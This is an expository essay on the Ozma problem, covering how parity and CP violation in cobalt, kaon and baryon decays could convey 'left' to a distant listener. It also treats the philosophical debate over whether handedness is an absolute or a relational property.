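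We used the right-hand rule in this check, but the listeners don't need it. A left-hand rule would reverse the arrows for both the spin and the field, but the electrons would still circulate clockwise. The message describes only where the electrons go, so it also avoids the problem with the compass, which depended on the names of the magnetic poles.

The Contemporary Physics Education Project's *Symmetries and Antimatter* (2018) gives a version based on the nucleus. If most of the electrons go up, the front edge of the spinning nucleus moves from right to left. This agrees with the coil, but it is easier to tell which way electrons flow through a wire than which way a nucleus spins.

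The isotope matters too. The Washington team later tested cobalt-58, which emits positrons, and found that more of them leave in the direction of the spin than against it. A listener who used cobalt-58 by mistake and took the positrons for electrons would make a glove for the wrong hand.

The cobalt only favours one direction, but the listener could quickly tell which. With a 60–40 split, the listener would need about 37 electrons, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 about which end receives more, the same number of observations as for the draught in the corridor. A one-microcurie source undergoes 37,000 decays a second, and Wu used a few microcuries.

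### A listener made of antimatter

Every kind of particle has an antiparticle with the same mass and the opposite charge, though a few particles, such as the photon, are their own antiparticles. Antiprotons, antineutrons and positrons could in principle form anti-atoms of every element, with the same atomic weights as ours. A listener made of such atoms could follow the first step of the message without noticing anything wrong, and would take "electrons" to mean positrons, the light particles that surround the nuclei of its own atoms.

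An anti-cobalt nucleus should emit its positrons mostly along its spin. Its magnetism is also reversed, so its spin lines up against the field, and the positrons leave against the field, just as our electrons do. The listener stands where most of them fly away from it, so the field points towards it and the current in its wire runs anticlockwise. But the wire's moving charges are positrons, which are positive, so they move anticlockwise with the current. The listener calls this direction "clockwise", so it swaps left with right and makes a right glove.

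Feynman told this as a story. After a long exchange of messages, we meet the alien in space and hold out a right hand. If the alien holds out its left hand, we should keep away, because matter and antimatter destroy each other when they touch.

Nobody has made anti-cobalt, so this prediction comes from theory and from experiments on other particles. The idea is that replacing every particle by its antiparticle, an operation called C, makes up for the reflection P. According to a diagram in Physics Today (1966), cobalt's mirror image does not occur in nature unless we apply C as well.

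If doing both operations, CP, were an exact symmetry of the laws, the old proof would work again:

F(CPm, CPc) = CP F(m, c).

The operation would leave the pulses the same, since their timing doesn't change and a photon is its own antiparticle. The same message would lead one listener to make a left glove and the other to make a right glove out of antimatter. Parity violation would then only have changed which bit was missing. We could teach "left" to anyone who knew what we meant by "matter", but we couldn't explain "matter".

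This would not matter much to the glove-maker in practice, because astronomical evidence suggests that other stars and planets are made of the same sort of matter as ours, which gives us reason to expect that the listener is too. But that is a fact about what the universe contains, and the Ozma problem is whether the laws of physics alone are enough to communicate which side is left.

### Asking about kaons first

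In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay found that CP is not an exact symmetry. Neutral kaons come in a short-lived and a long-lived form. If CP symmetry were exact, the long-lived form would never decay into two pions, but the experimenters saw it do so occasionally. In his lecture that year, Feynman said that physicists had believed "until a few months ago" that antimatter reversed the result of the experiment. He was probably referring to this discovery.

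The decay into two pions proves that the symmetry is broken, but it doesn't help with the message. It produces one positive and one negative pion, and a listener made of antimatter would see the same products at the same rate. We need an experiment whose result distinguishes positive from negative charge.

The same kaons provide one. A long-lived kaon can decay into a negative pion, a positron and a neutrino, or into a positive pion, an electron and an antineutrino. The decays with positrons are more common by about 0.3%, so that of every 10,000 such decays, about 5,015 produce a positron and 4,985 an electron. The glove-maker can therefore send another set of instructions before the order:

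"Make neutral kaons and wait until the short-lived ones have decayed. Among the remaining decays, compare how many produce the lightest particle in your atoms with how many produce its antiparticle. If the antiparticle is more common, follow the cobalt instructions as written. If the particle is more common, follow them and then swap left and right."

Both kinds of listener see more positrons than electrons, but the positron is an antiparticle to a listener made of matter and part of every atom to one made of antimatter. The listener can start with either kaons or antikaons, because after a long enough wait both leave the same long-lived form.

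The difference is small, so the listener would need about 170,000 kaon decays for odds of 20 to 1, by the same calculation that gave 37 electrons for the cobalt.

Larger differences exist in heavier particles. In 2001, physicists found CP violation in mesons (particles made of a quark and an antiquark) that contain a beauty quark, and in 2019 they found it in mesons that contain a charm quark. In one decay of a beauty meson, the asymmetry between particle and antiparticle is about 24%. But nobody had yet observed CP violation in baryons, the family of three-quark particles that includes the proton and neutron.

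*Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (LHCb collaboration, 2025) filled this gap with data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The collaboration studied the beauty baryon Λb, a heavy relative of the proton that can decay into a proton, a negative kaon and two pions. The experiment recorded about 41,840 of these decays and 38,850 of the corresponding antimatter decays, an asymmetry of 3.71%.

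Some of that difference came from the experiment itself. The collider smashes protons together, which makes slightly more baryons than antibaryons, and the detector is made of matter, which absorbs particles and antiparticles differently. To correct for this, the collaboration measured another decay in which it expected no CP violation. After the correction, the asymmetry was 2.45%, with uncertainties of 0.46 and 0.10 percentage points, which is 5.2 standard deviations from zero. In one group of decays, the asymmetry was 5.4%.

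A distant listener could use this result as a second test of whether it is made of matter or antimatter, by comparing the protons in the decays with its own. This would take far fewer decays than the kaon test, but it would require something like the Large Hadron Collider and similar corrections. The kaon test therefore seems the better choice for the message, though an ambitious listener could use the baryons as a check.

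### What if time is reversed as well?

A third operation, T, reverses the direction of time, like running a film backwards. Physicists have found no exception to the symmetry that combines all three, known as CPT. According to a theorem from the 1950s, CPT symmetry holds in any quantum field theory that obeys special relativity and in which things affect one another only locally. Theories that include gravity may not meet those conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the symmetry in nature. If CPT symmetry failed, the listener would only have more evidence for working out which side we call left.

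Three operations give seven ways to change the world, since we can apply or omit each one but must apply at least one.

| Operation | Does it reverse the order of time? | Is it a symmetry of the laws? |
|---|---|---|
| C | No | No (cobalt, 1957) |
| P | No | No (cobalt, 1957) |
| CP | No | No (neutral kaons, 1964) |
| T | Yes | No (later experiments on kaons and beauty mesons) |
| CT | Yes | No, if CPT is one, because P is not |
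| PT | Yes | No, if CPT is one, because C is not |
| CPT | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

Only CPT symmetry can still prevent two listeners from detecting a difference between them, but it reverses the order of time. The glove-maker and the listener already share that order because they exchange messages: the glove-maker sends a question, the listener receives it, and the answer arrives later.

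The proof that worked for a mirrored listener fails for a CPT-reversed one. A reflection leaves the pulses unchanged, but CPT also reverses time. Someone who receives the pulses and then makes a glove becomes, in our order of time, someone who starts with a finished glove, takes it apart, and then sends out the pulses in reverse. Even a message that reads the same in both directions would not help, because this listener would still be sending it rather than receiving it. So these operations leave no ambiguity between correspondents who share an order of time, provided that the same laws hold in both places.

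Lee and Yang also raised the possibility, at the end of their paper, that there may be two kinds of proton, right-handed and left-handed, and that our part of the universe happens to contain almost only one kind. The laws could then have mirror symmetry after all, if the reflection also exchanged the two kinds. A listener made of the other kind would get reversed results in the cobalt experiment and everything that depends on it, and no message of pulses could reveal this.

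We are unlikely to mislead such a listener by radio. It could receive our pulses only if its particles responded to the same electromagnetic field as ours. Lee and Yang noted that both kinds of proton could do so, but that experiments could then create them in pairs. Nobody has found the second kind. If it responds only to a separate field, the listener could not receive our pulses, so we could not mislead it about left and right.

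### Could a molecule do the job?

Feynman's beet sugar could not define "left" for a listener on another planet, because its mirror-image form seemed equally possible there. But the weak force also acts between the electrons and nuclei of ordinary atoms, so the two forms of a handed molecule should have slightly different energies. If the listener could tell which form had the lower energy, we could define "left" with a chemical instead of cobalt near absolute zero or a beam of kaons.

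The two forms are related in the same way as the quantum gloves G⁺ and G⁻, which combined a mirror-even state S with a mirror-odd state A. Let W be the part of the energy that comes from parity violation, which changes sign under reflection. Its average in S must equal its own negative, so it is zero, and the same is true of A. In the handed forms, only the terms that combine S and A remain:

⟨G⁺|W|G⁺⟩ = w and ⟨G⁻|W|G⁻⟩ = −w,

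where w is the real part of ⟨S|W|A⟩. The two forms therefore differ in energy by 2w.

Physicists have already seen the weak force at work in single atoms. Lev Barkov and Max Zolotorev, for example, found in 1978 that bismuth vapour very slightly rotates polarised light. This is the experiment Feynman wanted to do with beet sugar. *Towards detection of molecular parity violation via chiral co-sensing* (2024) describes detecting parity violation in any molecule, handed or not, as a challenge that nobody has yet met. One method would compare how the nuclei in a molecule's two mirror-image forms respond to a magnetic field. But if the experimenters used separate samples, they would have to reproduce the field to within parts per trillion, which is beyond current technology.

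The search was still going on in 2025 and 2026. *Atomic Parity Violation* (2026) cites laser experiments from 1999 and 2002 that could only set limits on the difference in CHFClBr, a small handed molecule. Heavier atoms should make the effect larger, and *Chiral environment effects on the dynamics of a central chiral molecule* (2025) cites studies of compounds containing ruthenium, osmium and rhenium, and of handed molecules that could be held in ion traps. *Ultracold Amplification Proposal for Parity Violation in Chiral Molecules* (2026) proposes another way to enlarge the signal but reports no detection.

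Avshalom Elizur and Meir Shinitzky proposed using molecules for the message to Feynman's alien. They put the energy difference between the mirror-image forms of molecules such as amino acids at about 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolts. To make it visible, they combine a reaction in which each form promotes its own production with an interaction involving one of water's two spin forms, which differ in whether the two hydrogen nuclei spin the same way. They argue that this would give an absolute definition of left and right, whereas cobalt gives only a statistical one.

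However, chance produces much larger imbalances than the weak force does. At room temperature, the typical thermal energy is about 0.026 electronvolts, so in equilibrium the favoured form would lead by only about two molecules in 10¹⁵. In 6 × 10²³ molecules (about 90 grams of the amino acid alanine), it would lead by roughly 1.2 billion. But if each molecule took either form at random, one form would typically lead by about √(6 × 10²³), or 780 billion.

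A reaction that amplified whichever form was ahead would therefore usually amplify chance. The favoured form would end up ahead in about 50.06% of flasks, and the listener would need about a million flasks to match the odds given by 37 electrons from cobalt. Elizur and Shinitzky's extra step with water would have to do far better, and it is hard to be confident that it would without a measurement of the energy difference.

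The same problem affects attempts to explain why life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids. The TRIUMF slides note that the energy difference between the two forms is too small to have determined which one life uses, and mention a suggestion that neutrinos from exploding stars destroyed more of one form than the other. If something like this happened everywhere, the listener's proteins might have the same handedness as ours, and we could explain "left" using a sample of its own tissue. An antimatter listener would still get the answer backwards, so we would first have to ask about kaons to find out whether the listener was made of antimatter.

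## Does a law that favours one hand make left and right different properties?

The cobalt message works because the weak force favours the same hand wherever anyone has tested it. This seems to support Kant. If left and right things behave differently, some difference between them presumably explains it, and the glove-maker's goal could be about that difference rather than which gloves match which.

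### Earman's argument

John Earman made this case against relationalism in 1989. His example was an experiment from 1957, which Saunders describes. Frank Crawford's group fired negative pions at protons. Some collisions produced a neutral kaon and a neutral hyperon (a heavier relative of the proton), and the hyperon then decayed into a proton and a new pion. The paths of the incoming pion and the hyperon define a plane, and the new pion left on one side of that plane more often than on the other. If u, v and w are the directions of the incoming pion, the hyperon and the new pion, then

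(u × v)·w

was positive more often than negative. Reversing all three axes reverses all three vectors, and (−1)³ = −1, so mirror symmetry would have made positive and negative values equally common.

We need a hand rule for the cross product to say which side of the plane the new pion is more likely to emerge on. But a relationalist thinks the only facts about handedness are facts about which objects match, so there is no property of being right-handed that we could use to state the law. Earman concluded that the relationalist "does not have the analytic resources for expressing" such a law.

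A law that favours one hand can't be dismissed as a convention, as the hand rule for magnets can. The essay *Symmetry Breaking* describes an imaginary law that puts a visible, ghostly right hand around every spinning object, with its fingers curled in the direction of the spin. A mirror parallel to the plane of rotation leaves the spin unchanged but turns the ghostly hand into a left hand, which the law forbids. Cobalt behaves as if it had a ghostly left hand, with most of the electrons it emits leaving in the direction of the thumb.

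### Three laws for handrons

Oliver Pooley invented a simpler example, which Dasgupta uses to show that Earman went too far. Suppose that the basic components of matter are tiny hand-shaped particles called handrons. They are red or green, and some of them change colour when they collide. Physicists find that the left-handed ones always change colour and the right-handed ones never do. They could state this as any of three laws:

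1. **The absolutist law.** A handron changes colour on collision if and only if it is left-handed.
2. **The Machian law.** A handron changes colour on collision if and only if it matches Changy, a particular handron that someone once saw change colour.
3. **The minimal law.** If two handrons match, one changes colour on collision if and only if the other does. If they are of opposite kinds, one changes if and only if the other does not.

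In the absolutist law, "left-handed" has to name a physical property. Dasgupta lists three candidates: a basic property of the handron itself, alignment with a field that fills space, and location in one of two classes of hand-shaped regions of space.

A relationalist can accept the other two laws. The second is named after Ernst Mach, whom philosophers usually credit with a similar idea about motion. Water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. Newton took this as evidence of absolute motion, but Mach's idea was that the water climbs because it spins relative to the distant stars. Such laws are no use for imagined systems that lack the special object. Cosmologists often model universes in which heavy elements never form, so that there are no such stars, and a law about Changy would not apply to a world without Changy.

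The minimal law avoids this problem because it names no particular handron. To see exactly what it leaves out, let h be +1 for one kind of handron and −1 for the other, with the signs chosen however we like. Let c be +1 for a handron that changes colour when it collides and −1 for one that doesn't. For any two handrons i and j, the minimal law is

cᵢcⱼ = hᵢhⱼ.

Multiplying both sides by cⱼhᵢ gives cᵢhᵢ = cⱼhⱼ. The product of c and h is therefore the same for every handron. If we call it s, then

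cᵢ = s hᵢ.

The minimal law requires s to be the same everywhere but doesn't fix its sign. The Machian law fixes the sign by reference to Changy, and the absolutist law fixes it by reference to whatever property "left-handed" names.

### Two handrons about to collide

If a world contains only two matching handrons that are about to collide, the minimal law gives c₁ = c₂ = s, so either both change colour or neither does. Both futures are consistent with the law and with everything a relationalist can say about the world beforehand. An absolutist instead describes two different worlds, one with two left handrons and one with two right ones, each with only one possible future.

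Adding more handrons still leaves only one choice. Five handrons could change or keep their colours in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If three are of one kind and two of the other, the minimal law permits only two of these ways, one in which the three change and one in which the two do. The choice between them is the same one bit that Gardner's listeners were missing, and here a single collision supplies it.

The minimal law also gives no probabilities for the two outcomes, unlike a law on which left handrons change colour 80% of the time. Dasgupta therefore calls it incomplete. Cobalt already obeys a probabilistic law, which leaves the outcome of each decay open. A minimal law for cobalt would also leave open which hand is favoured. It would give the size of the imbalance between the two directions and require every sample to favour the same hand, but it would give no odds on which hand that is.

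The minimal law also makes the result of one collision depend on others far away. Suppose two matching handrons are about to hit something at the same moment, on opposite sides of the galaxy. The law guarantees that both will change colour or neither will. If there have been no earlier collisions, nothing about either handron or its surroundings settles which, and no signal has time to pass between them. (This would not let anyone send a message, because nobody at either end can choose the result.)

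### A cost or a virtue?

Pooley (2001), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, defends relationalism against Kant's original argument and agrees that a relationalist can state laws that favour one hand. But he argues that this comes "at the cost of non-locality". We normally expect an explanation when distant events always agree, and the minimal law states only that they agree.

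Dasgupta thinks this dependence on distant events, and the openness of the outcome, are virtues of the minimal law. He gives little weight to the general principle that physical laws must be complete and local, because many principles about space that were confidently held in the history of geometry turned out to be wrong. A better objection would be that we have seen handrons behave in a complete and local way, since every left one we tested changed colour. But we saw only that the handrons that changed colour all matched one another, not that they were aligned with an invisible field. Our observations would have been the same if every handron had been of the opposite kind relative to the field. Dasgupta concludes that the evidence supports the minimal law and nothing stronger.

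He also explains why the world looks more predictable than the minimal law implies. We always study a small part of the universe and already know how some other handrons behaved. If a new handron matches one that changed colour yesterday, the minimal law predicts that it will change too. The minimal law leaves the outcome open only for a universe as a whole, before its first collision.

One could reply that a field explains the evidence better, even if we can't tell whether the handrons that change colour are aligned with it or against it. Dasgupta answers that a theory on which they are "either aligned or against" leaves just as much open as the minimal law. That seems too quick, because a physicist who doesn't know whether a constant is positive or negative can still believe that it has one value, which determines what happens. The field theorist can likewise say that one of two complete,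 local laws is true and that we don't know which. The drawback is that no observation could tell us. We therefore have to choose between the minimal law, which leaves the outcome undetermined, and a field theory that includes a fact nobody can discover.

Dasgupta gives more weight to a problem about how physicists reason. A teacher might ask what happens in a world with only two left handrons, and then in a world with only two right ones. The correct answers are that both handrons change colour in the first world and neither does in the second. For a relationalist, the two questions seem to describe the same world, so they can't have different answers. Defining "left" as "matches Changy" doesn't help, because Changy is in neither world. Dasgupta thinks it would be unacceptable to tell physicists to stop asking such questions.

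Dasgupta's solution begins with a community that marks handrons with # or *. Two handrons with the same mark must match, and two with different marks must be of opposite kinds. There are no other rules, so the first handron can get either mark, and later marks must follow from it. The community might display a standard glove to keep usage consistent, but the glove doesn't define the marks. If they discovered that an illusion had misled them all about the glove, they would change its mark and leave the others alone. He suggests that we use "left" and "right" in much the same way.

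A relationalist can now represent an imagined situation by a pair ⟨W, f⟩, where W is a world and f assigns the label "left" to one kind of handron. The teacher's two questions use the same W with different labels. The label in effect supplies the missing sign s, so each question has one definite answer under the absolutist-sounding law.

Dasgupta recognises that this may look like a trick, since the pairs differ only in their labels, so he distinguishes two kinds of possibility. A *strictly* possible world is a rearrangement of those facts that have no more basic explanation, and for a relationalist there is only one such world with two matching handrons. He argues that the labelled worlds represent a *looser* kind of possibility, which rests on a slightly different notion of explanation. A critic could accept this as an account of how physicists reason and still object that nothing in the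 two handrons themselves settles what they will do. Dasgupta would agree, because he holds that the world is open in the strict sense.

### Does space need an arrow?

Newton's first law is about bodies that move without accelerating, so it needs a standard of unaccelerated motion. In *Reflections on Parity Nonconservation* (2000), Huggett argued that laws favouring one hand need an orientation of space in the same way. He thought Kant's argument from geometry failed, but that this argument from the laws resembled Newton's.

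Saunders discusses Huggett's example of two particles on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂. Let d = x₁ − x₂, and suppose that their energy of interaction is

V = 2d + d² = (d + 1)² − 1.

For one choice of the constants in Huggett's formula, the energy V is lowest at d = −1, where V = −1. The mirror-image arrangement, d = +1, has V = 3. Particle 1 is therefore more likely to be on the negative side of particle 2. But the law has no definite meaning until we know which direction along the line is negative, so Huggett held that space must contain an arrow. In three dimensions the arrow becomes an orientation.

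Saunders replies that the two particles are like Kant's lone hand. If we reverse the axis, the energy becomes −2d + d², and the new formula describes the same behaviour. The choice of direction makes a difference only when there is a second handed thing to compare with the first. If we add another pair made of the same two types of particle, the law implies that both pairs will tend to line up the same way round, and we can say this without giving the axis a direction. Saunders quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who wrote in 1952 that God would not have changed the plan of the universe by making a right hand first instead of a left one. The plan could change only with the second hand, depending on whether God made it match the first.

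On this view, parity violation means that the laws fix how certain handed things are related. For example, the theory of the weak force fixes how the preferred direction in hyperon decay relates to the handedness of other decays, so we cannot reverse one and keep the other. Wolfgang Pauli joked that God is weakly left-handed, but Saunders would rather say that one of God's hands is weaker than the other and that nothing else distinguishes them.

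An orientation of space would explain why distant decays agree, because it would provide something at each place for the decay to match. Saunders thinks that the fields of the weak and electromagnetic forces can also explain this, because they exist throughout space, even where there are no particles. Distant places could then agree because neighbouring places agree all along a path between them. This answers much of Pooley's worry, but it isn't available to a relationalist who believes only in bodies and the distances between them. Saunders can still use it because he doesn't object to space or fields, and denies only that there are facts a complete reflection would change.

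He adds that non-locality also arises elsewhere in physics. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, electrons pass on either side of a coil and form a pattern of bright and dark bands. Changing the magnetic field inside the coil shifts the pattern, even though the field is zero everywhere the electrons can go. If physicists can accept this, a law that relates distant decays may not be such a serious problem.

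Hoefer (2000), in *Kant's hands and Earman's pions*, questions whether believing in absolute space helps. He argues that Kant's defenders can claim an advantage only if each part of space has a basic identity that doesn't depend on its relations to anything else. Suppose, for example, that "left" means filling one of a certain class of hand-shaped regions. A world in which all handrons filled the opposite regions would have the same distances and matches, so we could call it a different world only if we could say that the regions themselves were different. Hoefer considers this commitment a serious drawback and thinks it explains the experiments no better. One can also believe that space is real and reject these identities, but Dasgupta doesn't count that view as absolutism about handedness.

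### How many worlds are there?

The dispute becomes clearer if we reflect the laws as well as the contents of the world. Giulini would count this as mere covariance, not a symmetry. He uses gravity to show why covariance is easy to achieve. Suppose we double every distance in a system of planets and keep the timing of their orbits the same. All the accelerations double, but the force of gravity drops to a quarter, so Newton's equation no longer holds. If we also multiply every mass by eight, gravity produces 8/4 = 2 times the original acceleration, and the equation holds again. But this is the equation for a different set of masses, so it doesn't show that doubling the distances is a symmetry of the original equation.

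In the same way, if handrons obey a law that refers to an orientation of space, reflecting both the handrons and the orientation always gives a consistent result. To see whether the result is a new world, we can compare it with a third case, in which the orientation stays the same and the law is reversed.

| Case | Handrons that change colour | Orientation of space | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
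| Original | Left | Left | Yes |
| Handrons and orientation reflected | Right | Right | Yes |
| Handrons reflected, law reversed | Right | Left | No |

Someone who thinks the orientation of space is intrinsically left or right will count three different worlds, while someone who thinks the orientation is real but only its match with the handrons matters will count two. Saunders quotes Pooley as holding that if the orientation is real, a theory in which particles line up with it differs from one in which they line up against it. Saunders counts one world, because he thinks choosing an orientation only means choosing coordinates. In quantum mechanics, he treats the Hamiltonian H with the state Ψ, and the reflected Hamiltonian PHP⁻¹ with the reflected state PΨ, as the same theory written in two ways.

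The inhabitants could not tell the three cases apart, since in each of them handrons of one kind change colour and those of the other kind don't. The count of three seems the hardest to defend, because it adds a difference that plays no part even in the law. Choosing between one and two depends on whether we have a reason to believe in the orientation of space apart from the asymmetry it was meant to explain. The glove-maker has a similar choice. A preference for gloves that match cobalt decay has a clear meaning under any of the three counts, but the glove-maker could never check whether gloves match the orientation of space.

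### An accident of history

There could be independent evidence if the orientation were a physical thing with a history. Giulini notes that adding background structure to an equation never makes a law more symmetric. The symmetry can change only if the background gets its own equations and so becomes part of the contents.

For handrons, we could add a field φ that has a value at every place and changes sign when we reflect the world. Suppose that its energy is

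(φ² − 1)².

This is 1 when φ = 0, and falls to its lowest value, 0, at both φ = +1 and φ = −1. The energy is the same for either sign, but as the universe cools, the field settles into one or the other, and a tiny chance disturbance can determine which. If handrons obey the rule c = hφ, one kind changes colour where φ = +1 and the opposite kind where φ = −1. Reflection reverses both h and φ and leaves c unchanged, so this law has mirror symmetry. Physicists call the field's settling spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the laws have a symmetry that the settled state lacks.

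The missing sign s is now the local value of φ. Earman's argument would no longer apply, since the basic law favours neither hand and a relationalist can state it as a relation between a handron and the field around it. Once the field had settled, two matching handrons would also have a definite future, because the initial state would include their relation to the field. The agreement between distant collisions would have an ordinary explanation if the collision sites had once been close enough for the field in them to settle together.

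In the 1970s Jogesh Pati, Abdus Salam, Rabindra Mohapatra and Goran Senjanović developed theories of this kind for the real weak force. They proposed that the force has a right-handed twin that was equally strong in the early universe. The known force works through the W boson, a particle about 86 times as heavy as a proton. The twin would have its own W boson, which the symmetry breaking made much heavier. At low energies, the rate of a process that depends on such a particle falls as the fourth power of the particle's mass. If the twin W is 60 times as heavy as the known one, its processes should be about 60⁴, or 13 million, times rarer. Cobalt decay would then look almost completely lopsided even though the underlying laws treated left and right equally.

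Nobody has found the twin W. The ATLAS and CMS experiments at the Large Hadron Collider searched data collected from 2015 to 2018 for its decay into an electron or muon and a heavy neutrino. They ruled out masses below roughly 5 or 6 trillion electronvolts, more than 60 times the mass of the known W. These limits assume that the two forces have equal basic strength, and they depend on the mass of the heavy neutrino. The theories don't fix the twin's mass, so it could be beyond the reach of any collider we can build. They naturally explain why ordinary neutrinos have very small masses, but so do several theories without a twin force. The idea is still possible but has no direct evidence.

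If φ had settled the opposite way in another region of the universe, cobalt there would favour the other hand, and a listener there who followed the glove-maker's instructions would make a right glove. The old proof would apply again, with the value of φ as one more of the listener's circumstances, so no message made only of pulses could reveal the mistake.

Such regions, however, would be separated by walls where the field passed through zero, and a wall's energy is proportional to its area. When the universe expands tenfold in every direction, the area of a wall that stretches with it grows a hundredfold, while the volume grows a thousandfold. The walls' energy per unit of volume therefore falls only to a tenth, while that of ordinary matter falls to a thousandth. Heavy walls would by now dominate the universe, but astronomers see no sign of this. One possible explanation is that the laws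 slightly favour one side after all, so the walls collapsed long ago. Another is that the field settled before a period of very rapid early expansion, which carried the walls far beyond the part of the universe we can see. In that case, every listener within range of the glove-maker's radio would be on our side of the walls, and any of them made of matter could use the cobalt instructions to make a left glove.

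## Would left look different to a mirrored person?

The cobalt instructions tie "left" to something outside the person who uses the word. A human glove-maker might think she could do without them, because a lamp on her left looks different to her from a lamp on her right. She could then define "left" as the side where things look a certain way. This definition would help two people agree only if things on the same side looked the same to both of them, and the hardest case is a person with a mirror-image body.

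In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, Cutter (2021) imagines a distant planet, Mirror Earth, that is an exact mirror image of ours. People there have their hearts on the right, screws tighten anticlockwise, and most people write with their left hand. The glove-maker, Ada, has a duplicate there whom Cutter calls Twin. When a light flashes on the left side of a black screen in front of Ada, another flashes on the side of Twin's screen that we would call the right. Both women say, "There was a flash on my left."

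We can ask whether Twin's sentence is true, and we can also ask what the flash looked like to her.

### What Twin means by "left"

Twin's sentence is true, because her word "left" names the side we call right. Cutter compares it with "Australian". When Ada calls someone Australian, she means that the person comes from Australia. When Twin uses the word, she means that the person comes from Twin Australia. Nobody finds this puzzling, even though the two women use the word in exactly the same way. "Left" works similarly if a left hand is one that matches certain particular hands and fits certain particular gloves, since Ada and Twin are surrounded by different hands and gloves. (The fitting account allows the comparison because both planets are in one universe.)

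In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience* (2019), Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from the way things look. He asks whether someone could be wrong about left and right for a whole lifetime. Lenses that reverse left and right can create a temporary illusion, though he expects the wearer to adapt after a few days. But suppose a baby wears devices from birth that reverse left and right in all her senses and in the signals that move her body. A tree on her right always gives her the experience that we have of a tree on our left. Chalmers doesn't think she spends her life under an illusion. If she did, we would have to worry that evolution had made the same reversal in our ancestors, and that we too had always been wrong.

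Chalmers explains this by proposing that "left" names whichever relation normally causes a certain kind of experience in the speaker. He calls these experiences "leftish" and the view "left-right functionalism". A leftish experience indicates to us that something is on the left, but to the baby with the devices it indicates that something is on the right. Chalmers applies the same idea to size. On a planet where everything is twice as big, people would use "one metre" for what we call two metres, and they would be correct. We pick out directions and lengths by the part they play in causing our experiences, without needing to grasp anything deeper about them.

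So the look of left can help give the word "left" its meaning, but only for each speaker separately. If Ada told Twin by radio that "left" was the side where things look leftish, Twin might agree but point to the opposite side from Ada. If Mirror Earth obeyed our laws, Twin would follow the instructions in the cobalt message and find that Ada's "left" was the side she herself called "right".

### The mirror-image apartment

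It is harder to say what the flash looked like to Twin. Geoffrey Lee, in *The Experience of Left and Right* (2006), asks whether someone could get around as well as we do while having reversed experiences of everything. He describes an apartment and its exact mirror image. When a person with reversed experiences walks through the ordinary apartment, her experience at each step is like the one we would have at the matching step through the mirrored apartment. The reversal covers all the senses. Turning clockwise feels to her as turning anticlockwise feels to us, and a ball that hits her left elbow feels as though it hit her right.

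Lee argues that such a person is possible if relationalism is true. Let E(b, r) be the experience that someone with body b has on opening her eyes in surroundings r. For a relationalist, reflecting both the body and the surroundings changes no physical fact. If experience depends only on the physical facts, then

E(Pb, Pr) = E(b, r).

On Mirror Earth, this means that the flash looks to Twin exactly as Ada's flash looks to Ada. Now suppose we bring Twin to Ada's own apartment while her eyes are closed. Putting Pr in place of r, and remembering that two reflections cancel, we get

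E(Pb, r) = E(b, Pr).

Twin sees Ada's apartment as Ada would see its mirror image. Ada would notice the difference, because a sign that reads MIT would read TIM. (All three letters look the same in a mirror.) The two women therefore have reversed experiences of the same apartment, though either can reach for a lamp without missing it.

Lee illustrates this with imaginary people whose heads are red on one side and white on the other. Whatever they look at prints an image on their foreheads, and their experience depends only on which image lands on which colour.

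| Head | Room | Image of the bed | Image of the kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | Bed on the left, kite on the right | On red | On white |
| Red on the left | Kite on the left, bed on the right | On white | On red |
| Red on the right | Bed on the left, kite on the right | On white | On red |
| Red on the right | Kite on the left, bed on the right | On red | On white |

A mirrored head in the original room gets the same pattern as the original head in the mirrored room.

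One could object that Twin doesn't function just as Ada does, since she would at first find Ada's writing and street strange. Lee admits this, but he doubts that learning to read the other way round would reverse how everything looked to her. People who can't remember how to unlock their own front door still see the door on their left or their right.

### If handedness itself shapes experience

The argument fails if left and right hands differ in some intrinsic way and this difference affects what people experience. Let R stand for swapping left and right in an experience. Ada's experience of a mirrored room is the reverse of her experience of the original, so E(b, Pr) = R E(b, r). An absolutist of this kind adds that reflecting everything also reverses the experience:

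E(Pb, Pr) = R E(b, r).

Replacing r with Pr gives E(Pb, r) = R E(b, Pr) = RR E(b, r) = E(b, r). Ada and Twin would then have the same experience of Ada's apartment, and opposite experiences when each is at home on their own planet.

Lee finds this about as hard to believe as the idea that the world would look different if the whole universe were rotated by 180 degrees. He also considers a thought experiment in which surgeons separate all of a person's brain cells and fit them with radio transmitters, so that they keep firing exactly as before. If the person's experience continued, the arrangement of the cells in space would not matter, and neither would its handedness. But Lee does not treat this as decisive, because a computer simulation could copy the same pattern of causes, and it isn't obvious that the simulation would have any experiences.

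Evidence for the absolutist's claim would also be very hard to find. Suppose someone reflects Ada's body overnight, including the traces of her memories, and leaves her bedroom alone. If the laws have mirror symmetry, she will behave as the mirror image of an unreflected Ada who woke up in a reflected bedroom, so she will say that all the furniture has changed sides. The absolutist has to say that the room looks just as it did yesterday and that only her memories have changed. That is consistent, but nothing Ada says or does could support it over Lee's account.

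### Can Ada work out the shape of her brain?

Lee's equation has a strange consequence for someone whose body is perfectly symmetrical. Lee calls him Simon. Since reflecting Simon changes nothing, Pb = b, and therefore

E(b, r) = E(b, Pr).

Simon has the same experience whether the sign reads MIT or TIM. He can still walk to a chair on either side of him, because reflecting the room reflects his movements too, but he couldn't name the side the chair was on. Lee compares him to a person with red-green colour blindness, who sees the two colours in a less definite way rather than seeing both as red or both as green. Perhaps Simon's experience is similarly less definite about left and right.

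Ada's experience isn't like that. So it seems her brain must have been asymmetrical before she opened her eyes, and that she could discover this by thinking alone. This result surprises Lee, and one case makes him uneasy about it. If Simon saw MIT and then TIM, he could probably tell that the sign had changed. The relationalist may have to explain this by appealing to Simon's memory of the first sign, which had left an asymmetry in his brain. But then seeing something as on one side or the other would seem to depend on memory, and Lee doubts that it does.

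In *"The Experience of Left and Right" Meets the Physics*, Baker (2012) defends relationalism but thinks the conclusion about Ada's brain is too strong. Lee had suspected that laws like those of the weak force supported the absolutist. Baker replies, much as Saunders does, that such laws require only that decays of one type have the opposite handedness to decays of another.

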